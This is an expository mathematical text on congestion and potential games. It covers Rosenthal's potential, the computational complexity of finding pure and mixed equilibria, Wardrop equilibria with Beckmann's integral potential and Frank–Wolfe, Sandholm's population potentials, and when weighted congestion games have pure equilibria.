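There is no general account of what the potential measures, though it may have an interpretation in particular games. Monderer and Shapley observed that firms choosing how much to produce for the same market behave as if they were jointly maximizing a function, but wrote that they could not say what that function meant. Fabrikant and colleagues likewise find no natural interpretation of Rosenthal's sum as social welfare. In the prisoner's dilemma, Φ is highest where the players' total payoff is lowest, and vice versa.

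### How long an improvement path can be

The finite improvement property guarantees that players will reach an equilibrium, but not that they will reach it quickly. In the two-road example with ten drivers, they reach it quickly. If all ten start on the wide road, nine can move to the narrow road one by one. The first reduces their own cost by 9, the second by 8, and so on down to 1, so Φ falls from 100 to 55. The last driver has no reason to move because their cost would be 10 on either road.

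When costs are whole numbers, every improving move lowers Φ by at least 1, so the number of moves cannot exceed the total amount Φ can fall. With 1,000 drivers and 1,000 roads whose costs lie between 0 and 100, that amount is at most 100 million. The bound helps little when costs are huge. A fifty-digit number fits on one line of a page, but if Φ can fall by that much, the bound is at least 10^49 moves.

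Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty relative to the length of its description. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. This test is demanding here only if the description is short, because a computer could go through every combination of strategies in polynomial time if the description listed them all. With 100 players and two strategies each, there are 2^100 combinations, but a list of the resources and their costs at each load can be short.

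Following an improvement path is a form of local search, which starts from any solution and keeps moving to a better neighbour until there is none. In 1988 David Johnson, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis defined a class of such problems called PLS, short for polynomial local search. A problem belongs to PLS if a polynomial-time procedure can calculate the objective value of any solution and either find a better neighbour or confirm that there is none. The task is to find any local minimum, and one always exists. Each step towards it is quick, but the number of steps may be very large.

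Finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is a problem in PLS (polynomial local search), with Φ as the function to minimise and single-player switches as the moves between neighbouring strategy profiles. Fabrikant and colleagues proved that the problem is PLS-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PLS. No such algorithm is known.

Their argument for general congestion games is short. Suppose people choose between two rooms, and certain groups of three quarrel if all three end up in the same room. Each group's quarrel has a weight, w. The problem is to divide the people so that no one person could reduce the total weight of the quarrels by switching rooms. Alejandro Schäffer and Yannakakis had shown in 1991 that an equivalent problem in logic is PLS-complete.

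This problem becomes a congestion game if each group has two resources, one in each room. A resource has cost 0 with one or two users, and cost w to each user with three. A person who chooses a room uses that room's resource for each group they belong to, so their cost is the total weight of the quarrels they are in. A resource with three users contributes 0 + 0 + w to Φ, so Φ is the total weight of all the quarrels. A pure equilibrium is therefore a solution to the original problem.

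Finding a pure equilibrium is no easier when all players have the same strategies. Fabrikant and colleagues show this by adding a new resource to every strategy in a player's original set, with a different resource for each player, and then letting everyone choose from all the sets. Each new resource has no delay for one user and an extremely large delay for two. In equilibrium no two players share a new resource, so exactly one player chooses from each original set. Assigning each chosen strategy to the player who originally had it gives an equilibrium of the original game.

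The problem is also PLS-complete for road networks in which drivers have different origins and destinations, although the proof is much harder. In all three settings, some games have starting points from which every improvement path to an equilibrium is exponentially long, no matter which player moves next or which improving move that player makes.

### When all drivers make the same trip

The exception is a network in which all drivers share an origin and a destination and costs never fall with load, for which Fabrikant and colleagues found a polynomial-time method. The method replaces each road with n parallel lanes, where n is the number of drivers. Each lane has room for one car, and the lanes have costs c(1), c(2), …, c(n). Sending n cars from the origin to the destination in the way that minimizes total cost is then a minimum-cost flow problem, which can be solved quickly.

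A minimum-cost flow fills the lanes of each road in order of cost. A road with three cars therefore adds c(1) + c(2) + c(3) to the total cost, the same amount it adds to Φ. So the minimum-cost flow minimizes Φ, and Rosenthal's theorem implies that it is an equilibrium. In the three-driver network above, the road from S to X becomes three lanes that cost 2, 3 and 5. The minimum-cost flow sends two cars to T through X and one through Y, for a total cost of 15. The improvement path ended at this same flow.

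This method works because a minimum-cost flow problem with one origin and one destination has an optimal solution in whole cars. With several origins and destinations, the cheapest flow may split cars into fractions, a problem Rosenthal found with the continuous model. If fractions are acceptable, as they are with a continuum of travellers, the problem is a convex optimization problem and much easier to solve.

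Drivers can take a long time to reach an equilibrium even when a computer can calculate one quickly. On some networks, even if all drivers make the same trip and always take their best available switch, they need exponentially many moves from certain starting points. A computer can avoid this by minimizing Φ directly.

These are worst-case results, proved using games with carefully chosen costs. They rule out a guarantee that traffic settles quickly for every network and every choice of costs, but they don't show that it takes long to settle in an ordinary city.

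### Equilibria that survive small mistakes

Some pure equilibria depend on nobody ever making a mistake. Suppose two players each receive 1 if both choose left and nothing otherwise. If both choose right, neither can gain by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if the other player might choose left by accident, choosing left is better. Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibrium, defined in 1975, excludes such cases. It is a limit of equilibria of games in which players must choose every strategy with at least some small probability, as that probability shrinks to zero. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) adds that mistakes that reduce a player's payoff more must be much less likely than those that reduce it less.

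*The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) shows that these stricter requirements mostly don't make pure equilibria harder to find. In potential games with a suitably compact description, finding a pure perfect or proper equilibrium is PLS-complete, just as it is for an ordinary pure equilibrium. The method follows improvement paths while treating the probability of a mistake as a symbol, ε, so that costs become polynomials in ε. It compares two options for very small ε by their constant terms first, then by their coefficients of ε, and so on. When all drivers make the same trip, a perfect equilibrium can be found in polynomial time by computing a minimum-cost flow with symbolic costs.

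One can check that a combination is a pure equilibrium by trying each player's alternatives. But checking that it is also perfect is NP-hard, even with three players who always receive the same payoff. Finding a perfect equilibrium of such a game is easy, however, because one can choose the combination with the highest payoff once the small mistakes are included.

Allowing for mistakes can also make improvement paths exponentially longer or exponentially shorter. In one construction, most players face a problem with very long improvement paths, while two extra players each choose between d and e. If both choose e, everyone receives a large reward, and all the others have a simple reason to choose the same side. If both start at d, neither gains by switching alone, so the others have to follow the long path. Once each extra player allows for the other choosing e by mistake, both switch to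 e, and the game soon settles.

### Lotteries do not remove the difficulty

A mixed equilibrium might be easier to find than a pure one. Every pure equilibrium is also a mixed equilibrium, so a search for a mixed one has more possible answers. The search can also use techniques for continuous problems, because probabilities can vary continuously.

In general games, finding a mixed equilibrium is complete for another class, PPAD, which contains problems whose solutions are guaranteed by fixed-point theorems like the one behind Nash's proof. For congestion games, the problem belongs to both PPAD and PLS, so it is probably not complete for either. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, proved that it is complete for the intersection of PPAD and PLS, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in both classes. Again, no polynomial-time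 method is known.

They also proved that it is equivalent to a basic optimization problem: finding, to very high precision, a point where gradient descent would stop. Gradient descent lowers a smooth function by repeatedly taking a small step in the direction of steepest descent. Translating this problem into a game is difficult because lotteries don't pick out a single point. If a player chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average is 1/2, but the player never chooses 1/2.

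Babichenko and Rubinstein's remedy is to have two teams imitate each other. One team chooses a point x and the other a point y, and all of them receive

−(distance between x and y)² + ε·φ(x),

where φ is the function they should climb and ε is small. To stay close to the other team, each has to concentrate its lottery in a small region. If φ slopes upwards there, the first team can gain by moving slightly uphill. A move of length δ costs about δ² in imitation but gains an amount proportional to δ, and for small enough δ the gain is larger. So the teams can only settle where φ has no uphill direction left.

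The full proof needs many more players, because each of them can have only a few strategies. One player represents each binary digit of a number such as x. This creates a problem, because moving from 0111 to 1000 is a tiny step but requires four players to switch at once. An additional player who can override the final digits can make the step alone.

This result left open whether road networks are easier, because its proof uses interactions among five players at a time and strategies whose resources don't have to form a path. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) showed in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* that finding an exact mixed equilibrium is just as hard when players choose paths through a network and the delay on each road is proportional to its load.

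The proof first considers games in which players interact only in pairs and each pair receives a common payoff. The potential of such a game can contain products of two players' probabilities but never the square of one. The proof therefore starts from a known hard problem about functions with squares, and replaces each square by the product of two variables that are meant to be equal. Extra control variables handle the cases in which the two might differ. If some control variable lies strictly between 0 and 1, the paired variables attached to it must agree, and they directly give a solution to the original problem. If every control variable is 0 or 1, together they encode a solution to a local search problem, which yields a solution to the original problem.

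The last step turns the pairwise game into a road network on a triangular grid. Each player has two sensible paths, one for each strategy in the original game. Two paths of different players share one stretch of road, and the delay on it represents the interaction between the two strategies. The remaining delays make every other path strictly worse, whatever the other players do.

The players in this network have different origins and destinations. When all players share the same origin and destination, computing a minimum-cost flow is still a quick way to find a mixed equilibrium, because it gives a pure equilibrium, and every pure equilibrium is also a mixed one.

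## The case for a continuum of players

Rosenthal treated fractions of a driver as a flaw in the continuous model. The model's creators saw little harm in these fractions because they wanted to predict traffic on whole road networks, where one driver among thousands has no noticeable effect. Letting traffic divide in any proportion also allows a computer to find an equilibrium even for a large city, provided that costs never fall as load increases.

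### Leaving out one driver's effect

Beckmann and McGuire (1955), in *The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network*, divided the analysis into two levels. At the first, each road user takes traffic conditions as given, "unaffected by his own particular choice". At the second, the choices of all road users together determine those conditions. In equilibrium, the conditions that users take as given are the ones their choices produce. Suppose a road carries 600 vehicles an hour at an average of 30 miles an hour. The road is in equilibrium only if exactly 600 drivers an hour find it worth taking at that speed. If 700 do, traffic will increase and the speed will fall. If only 500 do, traffic will decrease and the speed will rise.

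Measuring traffic in vehicles per hour partly answers Rosenthal's complaint about fractions. It is hard to say how long a trip takes with 1.5 drivers on the road, but an average of 612.5 vehicles an hour is an ordinary measurement, and engineers can fit a smooth curve to observed speeds and flows. This works for busy roads but not for Rosenthal's own examples, in which only two or six travellers share a network.

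The assumption also fails for some users of busy roads. A large haulage firm noticeably affects traffic near its depots, and an army can too. Beckmann and McGuire regarded these cases as exceptions that would require changes to the basic model.

Economists had long assumed that a single trader has a negligible influence on prices. Aumann (1964) argued in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders* that a finite model doesn't fit this assumption, because each of finitely many traders has some influence. The assumption is exactly true in a continuum, where totals are integrals and changing a function at a single point doesn't change its integral.

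Aumann compared the continuum of traders to fluid mechanics, which treats a fluid as continuous, although it consists of particles, because calculating every particle's motion would be hopeless. He conceded that a shopping centre doesn't look continuous, but an economic policy maker in Washington sees only summary figures, in which a consumer is as anonymous as a molecule is to a physicist. The model is unsuitable where some participants, such as General Motors in Aumann's example, are not anonymous.

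Traffic planners also work mostly with totals. Beckmann and McGuire accepted that drivers place different values on time, risk and the nuisance of congestion, and that the same observed choices may fit several sets of values. They thought flows were usually enough for prediction, their main purpose. In their simplified model, drivers minimize only travel time. If traffic between two places uses several routes, those routes should then take equally long, which can be tested.

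Schmeidler also came to the continuum through traffic. *Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Schmeidler, 2019) includes a personal account. In the late 1960s Schmeidler was writing a doctoral thesis and needed money, so he took a second job with a team that advised on transport, mainly around Tel Aviv. The experts there knew how to optimize, but almost none knew about equilibria of games or considered that an equilibrium might be inefficient.

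The standard example in that work is commuters who choose a bridge or tunnel into a city every day. In most games, players can be sure of playing their part in a Nash equilibrium only if they guess correctly what each of the others will do. A commuter only has to guess how the traffic will divide, and daily traffic is regular enough to predict well from experience.

Lloyd Shapley pointed out to Schmeidler in the early 1970s that the load on a bridge can be undefined. Some sets of points on a line are so irregular that they have no length. If the travellers in such a set all chose the same bridge, neither the load on it nor the cost of crossing it would be defined. Ruling out such choices restricts what travellers can do together, although they are supposed to choose independently. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues remove the restriction by assigning a size to every set of players, but then some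 games have only approximate equilibria. Traffic models usually avoid the problem by recording how much traffic takes each route, not which travellers take it.

### The model and Wardrop's condition

The non-atomic model keeps Rosenthal's finite set of resources but replaces the players with amounts of traffic. It has:

- a finite number of types of traveller, each with a given total amount (on a road network, a type is usually everyone who makes the same trip);
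- for each type, a finite collection of strategies, each of which is a set of resources;
- for each resource k, a continuous cost function c_k, with a value at every load from 0 to the total amount of traffic.

An outcome divides each type's total among its strategies. Let f_S be the amount of traffic that uses strategy S. None of these amounts can be negative, and the amounts for each type must add up to its total. The load x_k is the sum of f_S over all the strategies that include resource k. If 1 unit of traffic from one town and 1.5 units from another cross the same bridge, its load is 2.5. As in Rosenthal's model, the cost of a strategy is the sum of the costs of its resources:

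C_S = Σ c_k(x_k) over the resources in S.

Wardrop's condition is that travellers use only the cheapest strategies available to their type:

if f_S > 0, then C_S ≤ C_T for every strategy T of the same type.

A division of traffic that satisfies this condition is a Wardrop equilibrium. All the strategies that a type uses then have the same cost, although different types may have different costs. Unlike Rosenthal's condition, this one has no "+ 1" in the cost of the alternative, because a traveller who switches to T does not change the loads.

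In the two-road example, the narrow road has cost x, its share of the traffic, and the wide road has cost 1. If x is below 1, travellers on the wide road could lower their cost from 1 to x by switching, so this is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium is x = 1, where everyone takes the narrow road at a cost of 1 and nobody can gain by moving to the wide road, which also has cost 1.

The condition uses "≤" because of this tie. Wardrop's original statement, quoted in IMA's *Network Models of Route Choice*, was stricter: all the routes in use had to take the same time, and a lone driver who tried any other route had to take strictly longer. Read literally, this would mean that the two-road example has no equilibrium.

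### From Rosenthal's sum to an integral

In their 1956 book, Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten proved that an equilibrium exists by minimizing the function that Rosenthal later adapted. For fixed amounts of traffic, it is

Φ = Σ_k ∫ c_k(t) dt, where t runs from 0 to x_k.

The table compares this potential with Rosenthal's when traffic moves from strategy S to strategy T.

| | Atomic game | Non-atomic game |
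|---|---|---|
| **Contribution of resource k to Φ** | c_k(1) + … + c_k(x_k) | area under c_k from 0 to x_k |
| **What moves** | one player | a small amount of traffic, ε |
| **Change in Φ** | exactly the change in the player's cost | approximately ε × (C_T − C_S) |
| **Loads at which costs matter** | whole numbers | all loads in the range |

For five drivers on a road whose cost equals its load, Rosenthal's sum is 15, while the integral is 5²/2 = 12.5. The difference of 2.5 is the total area of the five triangles where Rosenthal's bars rise above the line c(t) = t.

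The function took some time to find. Boyce (2005) examined the group's surviving papers in *Insights into the Why, How and When of the Traffic Network Equilibrium*. A summary from December 1953 suggests that Beckmann understood the equilibrium problem by then but had not yet found this formulation. The whole book existed in draft by May 1954. The draft introduced the sum of integrals without interpretation or comment, and none of the book's reviewers recognized the sum's significance.

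The book drew an analogy with mechanics, where equilibria also often solve minimization or maximization problems. Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004), in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies in the Economics*, quote the book's remark that this had led to "some speculation about nature's grand design". A ball comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl, where its energy is lowest. Similarly, drivers who care only about their own journeys can settle where Φ is lowest without trying to minimize it.

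### Why a minimum is an equilibrium

Rosenthal's proof moves one player. In a continuum, moving one player would leave Φ unchanged, so the proof for that case has to move a small amount of traffic instead.

The possible divisions of traffic form a closed and bounded set on which Φ is continuous, so Φ has a minimum. Suppose that at this minimum some travellers use strategy S although a lower-cost strategy T is available. If an amount ε of this traffic moves from S to T, resources in both strategies keep their loads. Φ loses a strip of width ε from the area under the cost curve of each resource in S only, and gains such a strip for each resource in T only.

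Since the cost functions are continuous, the height of a narrow strip is close to the resource's current cost. So

change in Φ ≈ ε × (C_T − C_S),

with an error that becomes negligible compared with ε as ε shrinks. Because T is cheaper than S, the right-hand side is negative, and Φ falls if ε is small enough. That is impossible at a minimum, so there can be no such S and T, and the minimum is a Wardrop equilibrium.

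For example, suppose 40 per cent of the traffic is on the narrow road. Then Φ = 0.4²/2 + 0.6 = 0.68. Moving another 10 per cent of the traffic there reduces Φ by 0.055, while the formula gives 0.06. Moving only 1 per cent reduces it by 0.00595, while the formula gives 0.006.

Unlike Rosenthal's proof, this one requires continuous costs. If a road jams as soon as its load passes some threshold, we can't infer the cost of adding a little traffic from the road's cost just below the threshold. As in Rosenthal's proof, costs don't have to rise with load.

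### The variational inequality

There is another way to state Wardrop's condition, which doesn't involve Φ. Suppose the cost of every resource stayed fixed at its current level, however the traffic moved. The cheapest way to divide the traffic would then be to send everyone by a cheapest strategy, and in a Wardrop equilibrium everyone is already using one. So if x_k are the equilibrium loads and y_k are the loads in any other possible division of the same traffic,

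Σ_k c_k(x_k) · x_k ≤ Σ_k c_k(x_k) · y_k.

The converse also holds. If some travellers were using a strategy that cost more than another available to them, moving them to the other strategy would lower the total cost with costs held fixed, so the inequality would fail for the resulting division. A division is therefore a Wardrop equilibrium exactly when it satisfies the inequality for every alternative division.

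This is a variational inequality, a kind of problem that mathematicians first developed to study differential equations in mechanics. According to Boyce and colleagues, Smith found this formulation of traffic equilibrium in 1979, and Dafermos identified it as a variational inequality in 1980.

The left-hand side is the social cost of the equilibrium, but the right-hand side isn't the social cost of the alternative, because costs would change as the traffic moved. In the two-road equilibrium, both roads cost 1. If these costs stayed fixed, every division of the traffic would have a total cost of 1, so the inequality holds. If half the traffic actually moved to the wide road, the narrow road would cost 0.5 and the average cost would be 0.75. The price of anarchy measures how much the equilibrium's social cost exceeds the minimum.

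### Why every equilibrium is a minimum

A minimum of Φ is always an equilibrium, but the converse needs another assumption, which is that costs never fall as loads rise. Φ is then convex. As the load on a resource increases, its contribution to Φ grows at a rate equal to its current cost, so the contribution's graph never becomes less steep. Such a graph never dips below any of its tangents. Adding up the contributions gives

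Φ(y) ≥ Φ(x) + Σ_k c_k(x_k) · (y_k − x_k).

If x is an equilibrium, the last sum is at least zero by the variational inequality, so Φ(y) ≥ Φ(x) for every alternative y. Every equilibrium is therefore a global minimum of Φ.

In the two-road example, Φ = x²/2 + (1 − x). Its slope is x − 1, which is negative until x reaches 1, so the minimum is at x = 1, the equilibrium found above, where Φ = 1/2.

The result is stronger than Rosenthal's. In Rosenthal's six-road example, costs also never fall with load, yet one of the equilibria doesn't minimize the potential. It is an equilibrium only because player 2 has to move as a whole, so it would no longer be one if each player were replaced by a continuum of travellers.

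When costs fall with load, an equilibrium can even be a maximum of Φ. Sandholm (1997), in *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets*, gives an example in which people want to make the same choice as others. In terms of costs, each of two options costs 1 minus the share of people who choose it. If people split evenly, both options cost 1/2, so nobody can gain by switching. Φ is at its maximum there, 3/4, and falls to 1/2 if everyone chooses the same option.

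With finitely many players, an even split would not be an equilibrium in this game, because a player who switched would make the other option slightly more popular and so lower its cost. In a continuum, no single player can change the split. But a small group can, and once either option has a majority, more players want to join it.

### Finding the equilibrium of a large network

Φ is convex when costs never fall with load, so a computer can search for an equilibrium by repeatedly lowering Φ without getting stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. The 1956 book offered no algorithm. Its authors knew one was needed but, as Boyce and colleagues learned from interviews, thought computers were not yet capable enough.

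Beckmann and McGuire outlined a procedure for predicting the effect of a new road. Planners would assign all traffic to the quickest routes at current speeds, work out the new speeds and repeat. Beckmann and McGuire expected the procedure to end if the change to the network was not too big. But it can go on forever, sending all the traffic back and forth between two identical roads, like the two drivers who always switch at the same time.

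A method that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956 avoids this by moving only some of the traffic. Correa and Stier-Moses (2010), in *Wardrop Equilibria*, describe how it works on a road network:

1. Hold all costs at their current levels and find the cheapest route for each trip.
2. Work out the loads if everyone took these routes.
3. Move the current loads towards those loads, and stop where Φ is lowest along the way.
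4. Repeat until the division is close enough to an equilibrium.

Suppose the cost of each of the two identical roads equals its share of the traffic. With a share of x on one road, Φ = x²/2 + (1 − x)²/2, which is lowest at x = 1/2. The method therefore stops halfway and reaches the equilibrium in a single step.

The tangent inequality limits how far Φ can be above its minimum. In Pigou's example, with 40 per cent of the traffic on the narrow road, the total at current costs is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.76. If everyone took the narrow road and its cost stayed at 0.4, the total would be 0.4. So Φ is at most 0.76 − 0.4 = 0.36 above its minimum. The actual gap is 0.18, but calculating the bound doesn't require knowing the minimum.

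Real networks are much larger, and IMA cites examples with a million pairs of origins and destinations and a billion routes in use. The Frank–Wolfe method doesn't have to list them all, because it finds only one cheapest route per pair at each step. It tends to zigzag as it nears the solution. Correa and Stier-Moses describe several faster methods, but report that most commercial programs still used Frank–Wolfe in 2010.

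No polynomial-time method is known for finding an equilibrium when drivers are indivisible and make different trips. The best practical argument for the continuum is probably that computers can handle divisible traffic on networks of this size.

### People who stay at home

The 1956 book also let the amount of travel depend on its cost. This only requires adding staying at home to the model as another strategy, with its own cost function.

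Suppose the cost of using a single road equals the share x of people who use it, and the values people place on the trip are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those who value the trip least are the first to stay at home. If a share z stays at home, the person among them who values the trip most gives up a trip worth z, so z serves as the cost of staying at home. Since z = 1 − x, the potential is x²/2 + (1 − x)²/2, and its minimum is again at x = 1/2. Half the people travel, each at a cost of 1/2, and they are the people who value the trip at 1/2 or more.

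### Sandholm's definition of a potential

Sandholm extended the idea of a potential to continuous populations in general, whether or not they share resources. The payoff or cost of a strategy can be any continuous function of how everyone divides among the strategies. The game is a potential game if these payoffs are the gradient of a single function, meaning that they are its rates of change as the amount of traffic on each strategy increases. In terms of costs,

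∂Φ/∂f_S = C_S for every strategy S.

If traffic moves from S to T, Φ then changes at the rate C_T − C_S, which the proof above relied on. The integral potential meets this definition. Adding a little traffic to S increases the load on each resource k in S, so that resource's contribution to Φ rises at the rate c_k(x_k). These rates add up to C_S.

When the cost functions are smooth, a potential exists exactly when

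∂C_S/∂f_T = ∂C_T/∂f_S for every pair of strategies.

Sandholm calls this condition externality symmetry, where an externality is an effect of one person's choice on other people. Extra traffic on T must raise the cost of S by as much as the same extra traffic on S would raise the cost of T. The two sides of the equation are equal because both are second derivatives of Φ, and the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Monderer and Shapley's four-move test relies on a similar principle for finite games.

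Congestion games with smooth costs always have this symmetry, because two strategies affect each other only through the resources they share. Suppose two routes share a single bridge, and each extra thousand vehicles adds 3 minutes to the crossing. A thousand more vehicles on either route then add 3 minutes to the travel time on the other.

Suppose a side road gives way to a main road, with load M on the main road and N on the side road, and costs M and N + 2M respectively. One more unit on the main road adds 2 to the side road's cost, but one more unit on the side road adds nothing to the main road's cost, so these costs have no potential. Wardrop's condition still makes sense and is still equivalent to the variational inequality, because the argument for equivalence holds costs fixed and doesn't depend on where they come from. Schmeidler's existence theorem doesn't need a potential either.

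A game with both cars and lorries still has a potential if each lorry adds as much to the load as two cars on every road, and all vehicles on a road have the same delay. Planners can then count each lorry as two units of traffic, which gives an ordinary non-atomic congestion game. This works even though a lorry may delay a car more than a car delays a lorry, which also seems to break the symmetry. It doesn't work in general for finitely many players, since some congestion games with weighted players have no pure equilibrium.

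Sandholm notes that the equivalence between potential games and congestion games doesn't hold for a continuum of players. The finite construction can't be extended to infinitely many players because the number of resources it uses grows exponentially with the number of players, and continuous potential games that are not congestion games are easy to find.

Sandholm's definition involves increasing the traffic on one strategy while the rest stays the same, which raises the total even though the model fixes it. The definition therefore depends on costs for amounts of traffic that never occur. This is harmless for roads, where a cost function can usually supply those values, but other games may have no natural way to choose them. *Potential in Population Games* (Milchtaich, 2024) avoids the problem by considering only changes that keep the total fixed, such as moving traffic from S to T. A local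 optimum of the potential is still an equilibrium under this definition.

### How traffic approaches an equilibrium

In a finite potential game, players who make improving moves one at a time must eventually stop. Sandholm proved a similar result for a continuum in which people switch gradually. The main condition is that, whenever traffic is moving, it moves on balance towards cheaper strategies. At any moment, Φ changes at the rate

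Σ_S C_S × (rate of change of f_S),

which is negative under this condition, so Φ keeps falling until the traffic stops moving. If traffic never stops while someone could still gain by switching, it approaches the set of equilibria from any starting point. Traffic can't circulate forever, as it can in some games without a potential.

However, it may not arrive in any finite time. Suppose everyone in the two-road example starts on the wide road, and those still on it switch at a daily rate equal to the amount each would save, 1 − x. Since 1 − x is also the share of traffic still on the wide road, that share falls at a rate equal to its own square, and after t days it is 1/(1 + t). A tenth of the travellers are still on the wide road after 9 days, and a hundredth after 99 days. The saving shrinks as travellers leave the wide road, so those who remain have less and less reason to switch.

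## When an equilibrium is guaranteed to exist, and when the guarantee fails

Rosenthal's theorem guarantees an equilibrium even if cost functions jump, or rise and fall in any pattern, provided that every player adds one unit to the load and all users of a resource have the same cost there. In the non-atomic model, a jump in a single cost function can prevent an equilibrium from existing, but travellers may differ in size and taste, and an equilibrium can exist even without a potential function.

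### Two taxis and one dispatcher

Rosenthal ended the network paper with a game in which a taxi dispatcher has to send two vehicles from A to C and wants to minimize the sum of their costs. The other player is a driver with one vehicle, who is going from A to B. Every vehicle can go directly or through the third place. The road from C to B is free, and the other roads have these costs for each vehicle:

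| Road | One vehicle | Two vehicles | Three vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B (2x + 3) | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| A to C | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| B to C (4x) | 4 | 8 | cannot occur |

Each cell of the next table gives the driver's cost, followed by the dispatcher's total for both taxis.

| | Both taxis through B | One through B, one direct | Both taxis direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Driver goes direct** | 9, 34 | 7, 11 | 5, 12 |
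| **Driver goes through C** | 0, 30 | 6, 15 | 7, 14 |

For example, if the driver goes direct and the dispatcher separates the taxis, two vehicles share the road from A to B at a cost of 7 each. The taxi that continues from B to C incurs a further cost of 4, and the direct taxi has no cost, so the dispatcher's total is 11.

That is the dispatcher's best reply to a driver who goes direct. But it leaves only one taxi on the road from A to C, so the driver can reduce the trip's cost from 7 to 6 by going through C. The dispatcher can then reduce its own cost from 15 to 14 by sending both taxis on the direct road. This makes the route through C worse for the driver, who returns to the direct road and reduces the trip's cost from 7 to 5. The dispatcher separates the taxis again, and the cycle repeats. Sending both taxis through B is never a best reply, so no cell is an equilibrium.

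If each taxi had an independent driver, Rosenthal's theorem would apply, and all three vehicles going direct would be an equilibrium. Each taxi driver would have a cost of 6, compared with 7 + 4 = 11 through B. The dispatcher also counts the other taxi's cost, which falls from 6 to 0 when one taxi is diverted. The diversion therefore reduces the dispatcher's total by 1, although it raises Φ by 5, the increase in the diverted taxi's own cost.

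### Unequal players and the order of arrival

A weighted player adds its own amount to the load and can't split it between routes. For instance, a lorry might add 2 units to every road on its route while a car adds 1. Rosenthal's proof also fails for weighted players, even though all vehicles on a road still have the same delay and no player controls more than one vehicle.

Rosenthal's sum adds up the players' costs on arrival, which come to the same total in any order. With weighted players, the natural version multiplies each of these costs by the player's weight, and then the order can matter. Suppose a car and a lorry share a road whose cost is the square of its load. The road's contribution is then

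- 1 × 1² + 2 × 3² = 19 if the car arrives first;
- 2 × 2² + 1 × 3² = 17 if the lorry arrives first.

So we can no longer assume that the departing player arrived last. If the road contributes 19 with both vehicles on it and 8 with only the lorry, the sum falls by 11 when the car leaves, although the car's delay was only 9.

If the road's cost equals its load, both orders give 7. Harks, Klimm and Möhring (2011), in *Characterizing the Existence of Potential Functions in Weighted Congestion Games*, worked out which cost functions avoid the problem. When players with weights a and b join a resource that already has load r, the order makes no difference if

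a·c(r + a) + b·c(r + a + b) = b·c(r + b) + a·c(r + a + b).

The condition always holds for equal weights, which is Rosenthal's case. For unequal weights, it means the costs at loads r + a, r + b and r + a + b lie on a straight line. Harks and colleagues derived the condition from Monderer and Shapley's four-move test, after multiplying each player's cost by the player's weight. This multiplication doesn't change which strategy has the lowest cost for each player.

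A single game involves only a few loads, so it may have an exact potential even if its cost functions are not straight lines. With three players of weights 1, 2 and 5, the possible loads are 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Harks and colleagues give a cost function with values 0, 5, 10, 8, 10, 10 and 10 at these loads. It rises, falls and rises again, but each set of three points that the condition compares lies on a line. At loads 1, 5 and 6, for example, the costs are 0, 8 and 10, a rise of 2 per unit of load.

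Cost functions must be affine, meaning that c(x) = ax + b, if every weighted game that uses them is to have an exact potential, for any number of players and any weights. As the weight of one of two players shrinks towards zero, the condition for an exact potential becomes that the slope of the cost function at any load equals its average slope between that load and any smaller one. Only affine functions have this property.

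### Which cost functions guarantee a pure equilibrium

A weighted potential only has to change by a fixed multiple of each mover's change in cost, which allows one more family of cost functions. Harks and colleagues proved that, for continuous cost functions, every weighted game has a weighted potential if and only if the functions are all affine or all have the form a·e^(φx) + b, where φ is the same for every resource but a and b may differ.

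Suppose every road with load x has cost 2^x, and let Φ be the sum of these costs over all roads. A car with load 1 and a lorry with load 2 share a road, so its cost is 8. If the car leaves, the road's term in Φ falls from 8 to 4, a drop of half the car's cost. If the lorry leaves instead, the term falls from 8 to 2, a drop of three quarters of the lorry's cost. These fractions are the same at every load, so each player has a fixed weight. If another road had cost 3^x, the car's fraction there would be two thirds, so no single weight would fit both roads.

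A game without a potential can still have a pure equilibrium, but Harks and Klimm (2012) showed in *On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* that a pure equilibrium is guaranteed only for the same cost functions that guarantee a potential. For any continuous cost function that is neither affine nor exponential, there is a game with three weighted players that has this cost function on every resource and has no pure equilibrium.

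Their example has six resources, each with cost x³. Player 3 has only one strategy and is there just to add to the load.

| Player | Weight | Option a | Option b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | resources 1, 2, 3 | resources 4, 5, 6 |
| Player 2 | 2 | resources 1, 2, 4 | resources 3, 5, 6 |
| Player 3 | 1 | resources 3, 4 | none |

If players 1 and 2 both choose a, resources 1, 2 and 4 have load 3 and cost 27 each, while resource 3 has load 2 and costs 8. Player 1 pays 27 + 27 + 8 = 62 and player 2 pays 27 + 27 + 27 = 81, before multiplying by the weights. The other combinations work in the same way:

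| | Player 2 chooses a | Player 2 chooses b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses a** | 62, 81 | 66, 80 |
| **Player 1 chooses b** | 66, 80 | 62, 81 |

Player 1 wants to choose the same letter as player 2, and player 2 wants to choose a different one. This is matching pennies, which has no pure-strategy equilibrium. Rosenthal's theorem rules out such a game when all players have equal weight.

If both players choose a, however, only player 2 can gain by switching, and the gain is just over 1 per cent. An n-approximate equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can reduce their cost by more than a factor of n. *A Unifying Approximate Potential for Weighted Congestion Games* (2020) cites a proof that a weighted game with n players always has a pure n-approximate equilibrium, and that no guarantee can be much better. This guarantee is weak for large games, since with 100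 players it still allows a player's cost to be 100 times what it would be if they switched to their best strategy.

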